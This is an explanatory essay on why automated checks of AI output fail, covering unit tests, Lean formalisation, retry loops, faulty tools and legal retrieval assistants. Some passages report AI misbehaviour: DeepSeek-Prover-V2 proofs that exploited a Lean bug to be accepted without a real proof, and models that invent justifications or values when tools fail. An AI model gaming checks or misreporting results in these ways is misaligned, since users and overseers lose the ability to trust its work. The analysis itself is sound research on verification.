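A unit test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing guarantees nothing about other inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. One model's program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs passed although they mishandled an empty list or were far too slow on large inputs.

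To measure how often this happens, Stroebl and colleagues checked programs with the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, a similar set. They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more test cases, as ground truth. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

The extended tests also had faults. The maintainers of MBPP+ had already withdrawn 21 broken tasks. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 more because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mostly because the tests compared very large numbers incorrectly. They left out another 43 tasks across the two sets because some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Some exercises also don't say what a program should do with an empty list. A test that expects an empty list back then gives a false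 alarm when a program raises an error instead, which the instructions also allow.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof can cover every possible input. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Many mathematicians and AI companies use a program called Lean to check proofs this way. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows. But someone must first translate the problem from ordinary language into Lean, and the kernel does not check that translation.

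Small details of the translation can change the meaning. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and by convention dividing by zero also gives 0. Suppose a programmer translates the phone company's billing policy using natural numbers. A customer with a $30 charge and a $40 credit then has a balance of zero, and Lean will confirm a valid proof that the company never owes anyone money, even though it owes this customer $10.

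Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in five sets of Lean problems used to test AI systems. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible faults in about 10,000 problems and proved 398 of them, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These totals include duplicate problems, and half of the proven faults come from one set that declared its problems as axioms, which meant a solver could "prove" a problem by citing it.

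Other faults were subtler. One statement in a set called CombiBench assumed that no smaller number had a certain property, but Lean could immediately show that one did. Because the assumptions contradicted each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could complete the proof in one line without solving the actual problem.

A wrong translation can also make a problem impossible to solve. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with proven faults, and two AI provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A faulty specification can therefore let wrong work pass if it is too weak, or block all correct work if it demands something false.

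The best-known case is Problem 124, an open question left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 2025, Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version of it to Aristotle, an AI prover, which found a proof that Lean accepted. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the Lean version was weaker than what Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection that the Lean version came from, reports that the statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but that Aristotle's proof did not use it. The two accounts disagree about whether the flaw mattered, and Lean's acceptance of the proof cannot settle this because Lean would accept it in either case.

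### How often translations go wrong

The collection in *Formal Conjectures* gives some idea of how often careful people mistranslate statements. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but contributors have still had to fix 291 wrong translations, about one for every 26 of the 7,559 statements now in the collection. The true error rate is probably higher, since this count excludes errors nobody has found.

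*Formal Conjectures* sorts these errors by where they start, and the same scheme fits a company that turns its policies into logic. Sometimes the original is clear but the translator gets it wrong, as when a programmer applies the phone company's rule for cheaper plans to every change of plan. Sometimes the original leaves something out. The policy may not cover a customer who switches to a cheaper plan and back within a month, but the program still has to handle that case. Sometimes the original is itself a mistake, so even a perfect translation enforces the wrong rule. Most of the 291 errors came from translation.

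Translation can reveal such gaps. Repeated attempts to formalise another Erdős question, Problem 978, showed that the original wording needed several extra conditions, and the published question now includes them. The maintainers of the collection also regularly run an automated prover on their open problems, and a surprisingly easy proof or disproof is usually a sign of a bad translation. A company could similarly check whether its logic implies anything a clerk would recognise as absurd, such as that nobody ever has a credit balance.

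Language models are less reliable at finding these errors by reading. Ammanamanchi and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 92 problems and their translations, and asked about six types of error in each. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. That works out to a false alarm in about half of the checks where there was no error. The model was much worse at noticing that the Lean statement misrepresented the original problem than at noticing a missing condition. A person therefore still has to read most of the flagged translations.

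### What a checked proof says about the written one

When a proof checker accepts a proof of a correct statement, the accompanying explanation may still be wrong. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports a case in which ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle turned it into Lean. The researchers found a gap in ChatGPT's draft only after Lean had accepted the result. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and discovered that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked, so Lean had not verified the draft they had meant to check.

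*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes the same objection to a much more prominent result. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a written proof and a Lean proof. The paper argues that the two do not correspond, which is an objection to treating the Lean proof as evidence that the written argument is sound. The mismatch would not undermine the theorem, because OpenAI took the formal statement almost unchanged from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, where people other than the prover's makers had already written it.

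Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. The proof concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often real translations fail.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Lean blog Xena, describes the code as a valuable signal but warns that AI-written code needs several tests before it counts as confirmation. For many of the 722 papers, nobody has yet run those tests systematically.

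### Faults in the checker itself

A proof checker can itself have bugs. In older versions of Lean, one command could report success without producing a proof checked by the kernel, the part of Lean that everything else relies on. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three supposed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on this bug. They warn that provers trained to get proofs accepted will find such loopholes. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but in 2026 they also had to fix one in the kernel. A separate tool can now recheck proofs, allowing only a short list of axioms.

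In a more expensive example from ordinary software, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, a program called the Content Validator had approved the update. The validator correctly applied its rule, but the rule assumed that the software on customers' machines would supply 21 input values, and it supplied only 20. The update was the first to make real use of the twenty-first value, so the machines crashed when they tried to read a value that was not there.

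### Retrying until something passes

Many wrappers respond to a rejection by asking the model again until an answer passes. Take the billing rule that accepts only $30 and $60, now as a check on finished answers. Each attempt is right with probability p = 0.2 ($60) and wrong but accepted with probability q = 0.1 ($30). Otherwise the check rejects it and the model tries again. Assuming the attempts are independent, the first accepted answer is right with probability

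p / (p + q) = 0.2 / 0.3 = 67%

This is far better than the 20% the model manages alone, but more attempts cannot improve on it. After one attempt, 20% of customers have the right answer, 10% have a wrong one and 70% have none. After five attempts, the figures are 55%, 28% and 17%, so there are still about two right answers for every wrong one. Raising the limit takes a better model or a check that accepts fewer wrong answers. False alarms lower the limit because they reduce p without changing q.

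Stroebl and colleagues measured these limits on programs written by models of different strengths, collecting at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They then calculated how accurate each model would be if it could retry without limit until it passed the original tests. Among programs that passed, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Several weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, however many times they retried. Programs that passed but were wrong also followed style instructions, such as how to name variables, less well than correct programs did.

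With a mixture of tasks, retrying becomes less useful with each attempt. Easy tasks tend to pass early, so the later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, on which an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with values estimated from Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the language model solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results:

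| Attempt | Tasks still without an accepted program | Share of programs accepted at this attempt that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 84% |
| 2nd | 33% | 58% |
| 3rd | 18% | 42% |

By the third attempt, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, and if it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one. This holds even if computing is free.

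The measured results follow the same pattern. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that was accepted a penalty between 0 and 8, then replayed the attempts 1,000 times in random order. The best number of attempts was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, meaning the model should not have attempted the tasks at all. But the best number varied a good deal between models, and for some it was much higher when the penalty was low.

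The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but its models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models solve nearly all such exercises at the first attempt, so the paper's percentages are out of date. The limit of p/(p + q) still holds, because it applies to any model whose check accepts some wrong answers. People wrote the tests used in the paper. Stroebl and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when a model writes its own tests, as coding agents often do, but they did not measure this.

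### Making the check stricter

Some checks give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer chooses the score an answer needs to pass. A higher threshold stops more wrong answers but also more right ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every possible threshold, the share of right answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass. The ratio of those two shares is the likelihood ratio (1 − f)/m from the previous section, and it determines how accurate the accepted answers are.

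Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, prove that the shape of this curve fully determines the accuracy of two common methods on a given question. One retries until an answer passes the threshold, and the other generates a fixed number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The first is more accurate for the same limited amount of computing, but with unlimited computing both reach the same accuracy.

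They also show that results with a small budget generally do not predict results with a large one. Suppose a model is right half the time, and two checks both pass 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones at a lenient threshold. Either check makes the accepted answers 67% accurate. A large budget lets the system discard most answers, so it can use a much stricter threshold. At that threshold both checks pass 10% of right answers, but one passes 1% of wrong answers and the other 5%. The first now gives 91% accuracy and the second still gives 67%, a difference that a trial at the lenient threshold could not have revealed.

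A check can also do damage by discarding good work early. In verifier-guided search, a trained model scores partial solutions, and the system continues only with the highest-scoring ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this with plain repeated sampling, using two models with 7 billion parameters. On school mathematics, one version of the search was more than 20 points ahead when each method produced a single solution. With 16 solutions it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On harder problems, another version trailed by about 20 points. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the system found at least one promising path at every step but at some point discarded all of them.

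These figures count a problem as solved if any of the solutions is right. A user who receives a single answer benefits from plain sampling's lead only if another check can pick a right solution from the 32.

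## Do calculators and code interpreters remove arithmetic errors?

As the first billing example showed, a calculator can correctly evaluate the wrong formula. So can a code interpreter, a tool that runs a short program written by the model and returns the output. Either tool removes most slips in carrying out a calculation, but not errors in choosing the formula and the numbers. It also adds some errors, because the model has to pass information to another program and make sense of what comes back.

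### Six steps in one sum

Suppose a phone customer has a $60 plan with a 20% discount and made $18 of roaming calls, which the discount doesn't cover. She owes $60 × 0.8 + $18 = $66. To get that figure from a calculator, the model has to complete six steps, and it can fail at any of them even if the calculator works correctly.

| Step | What can go wrong | Amount on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to call a tool | The model does the sum itself and slips | $68 |
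| Choose the tool | It calls one that forecasts bills from past months | $71 |
| Write the input | It enters (60 + 18) × 0.8 | $62.40 |
| Run the tool | The connection times out and the model guesses | $65 |
| Read the result | The calculator works in cents and returns 6600, which the model reads as dollars | $6,600 |
| Use the result | The model receives $66 but keeps its own earlier estimate | $70 |

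A wrapper can prevent the $68 error by not leaving the model to decide when to use a calculator. *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025) describes a system in which a prompt extracts every equation from a finished draft, Python recomputes them, and a model uses the results to write the final answer. But if the draft contained the wrong equation, such as (60 + 18) × 0.8, Python would still return the wrong answer, $62.40.

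Small input errors can have large effects. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which grades medical calculations step by step, gives the example of a formula that adjusts the QT interval, a heart measurement, for the pulse: QT + 154 × (1 − RR). With a QT of 360 milliseconds and an RR of 0.8 seconds, the result is 391 milliseconds. If the model leaves out the parentheses, a calculator returns 513, which is high enough to worry a doctor.

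*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) traces bad tool results to the input, to missing or wrong context, or to the tool itself. A malformed input usually triggers an error message that helps the model correct it, but a well-formed input that is wrong doesn't, and sending it again produces the same number. One of the prompts in *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) therefore requires the model to work out the solution again in words, without reusing any earlier expression.

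### Errors that survive a correct result

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model receives the right number. They had four reasoning models predict the output of short programs without running them. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time, and calculation errors were the most common failure. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 and carried the mistake through the rest of its answer.

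The researchers took 439 of these calculation errors. For each one, they wrote the failed calculation in Python, ran it, and gave the model the correct result together with the sound part of its earlier reasoning. The number of errors fell to 181, so about 41% remained. The share ranged from 37% to 45% across the four models.

The researchers wrote and ran the calculation themselves, so a wrong formula or a failed call can't explain the remaining errors. Sometimes the model didn't use the result in its reasoning, and sometimes it had also misread a loop or a condition in the program. In other cases it made new errors while revising. Abdollahi and colleagues don't say how often each of these happened. The 41% applies to a tool that supplies one number within a longer argument, whereas an interpreter that ran the whole program would have printed the answer.

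A model can also ignore a correct result from code. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models that run code while they reason about mathematics problems. In one example, the code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning. Errors of this kind made up at least 15% of all wrong answers for each of four models on each of four problem sets.

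The remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it wrote. The confidence score is the geometric mean, across all tokens in the code block, of the highest probability the model gave to any option for each token, so a few doubtful tokens lower it sharply. If the score is above a threshold, the wrapper instructs the model to accept the tool's result, and if it is below, to rethink. Average accuracy over five sets of problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. These were mostly small models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

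### Tool-induced myopia

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, compared seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition mathematics problems. They chose problems for which a language model had judged Python helpful but not sufficient. GPT-5 then judged each model's two solutions against each other.

| Model | Right without interpreter | Right with interpreter | Judge prefers the solution with interpreter |
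|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 47.6% |

The interpreter raised average accuracy by 5.5 points, but more than four-fifths of that gain came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The other five models gained little, and GPT-4.1-mini got slightly worse.

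The judge also classified the errors it found in solutions with correct final answers. With the interpreter, algebra and arithmetic errors became less common, but logic errors, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies became more common for nearly every model.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the underlying problem tool-induced myopia, in which a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. It may test many cases instead of proving a claim, or stop as soon as the code returns something plausible. The term doesn't cover using code for an exact calculation within a complete argument. Suppose the phone company wants to know whether its prices could ever charge someone more for using less data. A model runs code for every whole number of gigabytes from 0 to 100, finds no such case and answers "never". If the fault occurs at 20.5 gigabytes, the answer is wrong even though the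 code ran correctly.

The evidence that this is widespread is fairly weak. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models under test. It was told to count unjustified leaps as errors, which puts solutions that cite a program's output in place of a derivation at a disadvantage. Even so, its preferences were nearly balanced on average, and it preferred the interpreter solutions from the two models that gained the most accuracy. The researchers also read 70 solutions and found myopia in 54.3% of them, but they had picked the ones their measures rated most suspicious. Reasoning looked worse in solutions with more tool calls, but harder problems may need more calls.

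One could also reply that a correct answer may be all the user needs. For a phone bill, this seems right to me on grounds of cost, and one of the paper's own results supports it.

When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints, the judge preferred the new solutions to the old ones 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, almost back to the level without a tool. The reply is weaker when someone has to rely on the reasoning, such as a student, an auditor or the company setting its prices.

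### Calculators that return wrong numbers

Sun and colleagues started a line of experiments on what happens when a tool returns a wrong answer. They gave five models 300 short equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator result that they had corrupted in one of three ways. They changed a digit (25 became 21), added or removed digits (25 became 205), or flipped the sign (25 became −25).

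The models often copied the tool's wrong result and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47% below their best accuracy without a tool. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped a lot in some cases. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the warning raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%, but it raised GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. When the task was just to accept or reject a result, warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results.

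*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 14 newer models. The models wrote and ran code for 300 arithmetic problems, and the researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, flipping the sign half the time. The models solved 85.3% of the problems without a tool, but with the corrupted tool they gave the corrupted number as their answer in 35.5% of cases. The rate was almost as high, 33.5%, on problems they could solve alone. When the distortions were larger, by factors of up to about 100, the models still gave the corrupted number in 24.5% of cases.

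Skill at arithmetic did not protect a model from adopting wrong tool results. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems without a tool but adopted 60.4% of the corrupted results, while Muse Glimmer-30B solved 93.0% and adopted only 4.9%. If a working interpreter brings GPT-5.4-nano close to 100%, the tool would have to be wrong on roughly one call in ten before the model did better without it. No ordinary calculator is wrong that often, so the model should still use one, but other services an agent calls might be.

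Some models produced the right answer while reasoning but then gave a wrong one. When two Qwen reasoning models gave the corrupted number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and included the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Across the code and web-search tests, only 4.2% of answers that repeated corrupted content warned the user.

Six models adopted 40.2% of corrupted results when they came from the tool, but 1.8% when the same results were presented as information from the user. The models had a tool to call in one set-up but not the other, so the stated source may not explain the whole gap. Instructing the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% and did not reduce accuracy when the tool was right.

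These models relied on their tools too much, whereas those in the study by Xu and colleagues often relied on them too little. A general instruction to rely more or less on tools would therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

### Services that ignore part of the question

A calculator that turns 25 into 21 is artificial, but real online services also return plausible wrong numbers. Dip and colleagues, whose SilentGuard system was described earlier, tested 15 public research databases through their APIs (the interfaces that other programs use to query them). Eleven mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request and still reported success. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was about 2 to 691 times too large. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 where the correct count was 4,225. Of the 14 databases tested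 for incomplete results, six sent fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Three databases dropped a filter if its value contained a typo.

Suppose the phone company has 4,000 customers, 500 of whom are overdue and owe a $20 late fee. The model queries the number of overdue customers but gets the filter's name slightly wrong, so the service counts all 4,000. The calculator correctly multiplies 4,000 by $20, which gives a total of $80,000 in late fees instead of $10,000.

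SilentGuard looks for such faults with invariants, which are properties that any correct set of results must have. One test, described earlier, checks that the parts add up to the total. In this example, a working service would report 500 overdue customers and 3,500 others, which matches the total of 4,000. A service that ignores the overdue filter returns 4,000 for all three counts, so the two groups add up to 8,000 instead of 4,000. Another test changes the filter's value and flags the filter if the count stays the same. It caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names. A third test compares the request with the service's published list of parameters before the request is sent.

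On the researchers' own test catalogue, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7% of faulty runs. It did so almost entirely by withholding answers. In 95.8% of those runs, the reply was that the count could not be determined. Right answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%.

The results on nine of the real databases were more useful to users. The models received documentation with one filter name wrong, and SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised right ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Most of the benefit came from the parameter list, which did just as well alone. It immediately rejects a request with the wrong name, so the model can look for the correct one.

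Invariant checks miss faults that keep the totals consistent. On six new types of fault, SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts out of 216, all from faults that its test could not detect. When a count failed the test, an alternative version tried to repair it by querying another way. This version returned 79 correct counts instead of 41, but it also returned 102 wrong ones and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified.

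### When the tool fails or is missing

A tool may also return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that never returned the requested value. A question about an account balance, for example, might return the status "ok" and the value "#Zx!!". In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either presented an invented or unusable value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing.

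The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported the failure. It was zero when the status was "error" and 45.3% when the status was "ok" but the value had been blacked out. Requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered cut the overall rate to 0.87%. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

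Repeated failed tool calls don't seem to drive models to invent values. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that most invented values came in runs where the agent had retried the failing call at most once. After receiving partial data, agents repeated the call in only 55 of 609 runs, too few to show whether retrying would have helped.

The available evidence on missing tools is older. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, removed necessary tools from 575 tasks and asked each model whether it had what it needed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised that tools were missing in 70% of cases and GPT-4o in only 6%. Yet they completed similar shares of the tasks, 25% and 28%, compared with 67% and 68% when they had all the tools. But stopping does not count towards the completion rate. If a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal,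 recognising that a tool is missing is valuable even when the task stays undone.

### Newer models

Newer models need a calculator less for simple sums, but they don't reliably notice when a tool is wrong. In tests by Yang and colleagues, larger models and reasoning versions generally adopted fewer corrupted results. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted 19.2%, compared with 37.9% for the ordinary version. But GPT-5.4-mini adopted 48.8%, even though it solved 93.1% of the problems alone.

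Dip and colleagues found an even larger gap between ability and caution in three GPT-5.6 models. Sol was the most accurate of the three when the service worked, answering 98.6% of those tasks correctly. When the service failed silently, Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of runs, more than the 74.0% average for the open models. Terra and Luna gave wrong counts in 62.3% and 59.0% of runs.

A warning that the result had failed a consistency test cut Sol's wrong answers to 11.3%, but Terra's and Luna's stayed above 50%. When the researchers told the three models to run the test themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average, but accuracy with a working service dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models refused to answer most questions. When SilentGuard ran the test and withheld counts that failed, each model was wrong in at most 1.4% of faulty runs, and average accuracy with a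 working service was 98.1%.

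## Does checking against sources make answers true?

A system can give retrieved documents to the model before it writes, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or it can use them afterwards to check the answer. Using the same documents for both weakens the check. If the phone company's system gives the model last year's price list and then checks the answer against the same list, an outdated price will pass.

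### Four tests of a citation

Suppose a phone company's assistant tells a customer that the late fee is $20 and cites a page on the company's website. A check on that citation can apply four tests, each harder than the last.

| Test | Example of a failure | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The link leads to a page the company never published | A lookup |
| Is it on the topic? | The page covers roaming charges | A comparison of subjects |
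| Does it support the claim? | The page covers late fees but gives $15 | A close reading |
| Is the claim true? | The page gives $20, but the fee rose to $25 last month | Evidence from outside the page |

An answer can pass the first three tests and still be false, as in the last row. It can also fail all three and be true, if the model gave the right fee but attached a bad link. "Checked against sources" could refer to any of these tests, so a buyer has to ask which one a product runs.

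### What retrieval did for legal research

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw) dominate the databases that American lawyers search. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they launched assistants that retrieve legal documents and use them to answer questions. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

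Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions registered in advance. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice, and 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to three products and to GPT-4 without any documents. They graded the answers by hand, and another grader re-marked 48 of them and agreed on 85.4%.

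Their definition of a hallucination covers more than invented cases. It includes any answer that contains something false or is misgrounded, meaning it is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it or doesn't apply. For example, an answer would be misgrounded if it correctly said that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. An answer is accurate if it is correct and properly cited, and incomplete if it is a refusal or gives no source for its main claims.

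| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but two of them did so partly by answering fewer questions. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct responses, the Westlaw and Practical Law products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Practical Law's overall hallucination rate of 17% matches Lexis+ AI's, but when incomplete answers are excluded, hallucinations make up nearly half of Practical Law's remaining answers and about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

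The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its error rate, and the products differed from it in other ways. Westlaw's answers were also longer than Lexis+ AI's, averaging 350 words to 219, so they had more room for at least one false statement.

### Wrong documents and misread documents

A retrieval system usually ranks documents by how closely their text resembles the question, and passes the top few to the model. In legal research, a document with similar text may still contain law that doesn't apply. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, it offered a real opinion by a different judge. The plaintiff in that case was named William Luther, which probably explains the match.

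In other answers, the model had the right document but misread it. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force and cited the decision in which the state's Supreme Court had struck it down. Westlaw's assistant reported the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had ruled in a case about fraudulent loans.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. These percentages are estimates, because the researchers could see which documents each product retrieved but not which passages reached the model.

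Magesh and colleagues also noticed a possible fault in Westlaw's wrapper. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law, and its assistant never cited a flagged case in the answers they graded. But it sometimes repeated an outdated rule from such a case without any citation. They suspect that the system writes the claim first, then adds citations in a second pass and leaves out the flagged cases. If so, the filter leaves the wrong claim in place and removes the reader's best clue that it is wrong.

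### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Practical Law's assistant but not Westlaw's, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. In a statement carried by Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company objected that Practical Law's assistant was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the researchers had quoted the "nearly zero" claim without mentioning that it referred to the Westlaw product, which they had not tested. Both complaints were reasonable. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw product, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

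Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that internal tests on customers' real questions showed about 90% accuracy. He suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask. That could be true, and both results could be right, since Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose and don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But hallucinations were also common on the study's general research questions, and Dahn published neither the questions nor the grades behind his 90%.

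Dahn also argued that users can typically spot a wrong answer quickly from its references and Westlaw's warning flags. These checks work for a claim with a citation but don't help with an outdated rule stated without one.

LexisNexis replied, in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, that it had promised "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations. That promise concerns the first of the four tests. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still meet this standard.

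All of these figures describe old products. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, reports that LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August. It advises reading the study with caution for this reason.

### Real cases, invented quotations

In *United States v. Farris*, decided on 3 April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit has since dealt with a brief that began as a draft by one of the newer products, Westlaw's CoCounsel. John Farris had appealed against a longer sentence for a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a member of staff upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced the first draft. Howe worked on it for six hours and filed it. He prepared a second brief in the same way.

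The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. They searched for similar wording in other relevant authorities and found none, which ruled out a mix-up of citations.

The sources, two of the court's own past decisions and the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, were genuine. But the main brief also misstated both decisions. It described *Washington* as reversing a longer sentence of this kind, when the court had upheld it. It presented *Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, when he had conceded that he was a supervisor and the court had ruled for him on a narrow point about how to count participants.

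Howe agreed that the false quotations came from the AI and that he had failed to check the draft properly. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. It refused to pay him for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline and appointed a new lawyer to start the briefs again, which delayed Farris's appeal. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the account of how the mistakes arose is Howe's own.

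The citations in *Farris* pass the first two tests. Each source exists, and each concerns the same sentencing rule as the appeal. In 2023, by contrast, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and anyone who looked them up would have found nothing.

A check can produce this shift from obvious errors to subtle ones even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model makes 100 citation errors, 70 of them invented cases and 30 of them false descriptions of real ones. A database lookup removes the 70, which is a large improvement. But a lawyer who spot-checks the rest by looking up the names will find that every case exists and miss the false descriptions. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the study for general readers, suggests for this reason that an irrelevant real citation may do more harm than an invented case.

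Another mechanical check, searching each cited source for the quoted words, would have flagged all three quotations in *Farris*. Lawyers put changed letters in square brackets, as in two of these quotations, so an exact search would reject many genuine quotations. The search would need to allow for such changes. It would still miss the false accounts of *Washington* and *Anthony*, because finding those errors requires reading the decisions.

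### Tests of newer legal tools

Two prominent independent tests of newer tools leave out the products at issue here. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, published a comparison of legal research tools in October 2025. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT all scored higher than a group of lawyers on about 200 questions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. The tools had more trouble with questions that spanned several jurisdictions or asked for particular citations. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) questions the human baseline because the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to spend long on each question and no supervisor to send back weak answers.

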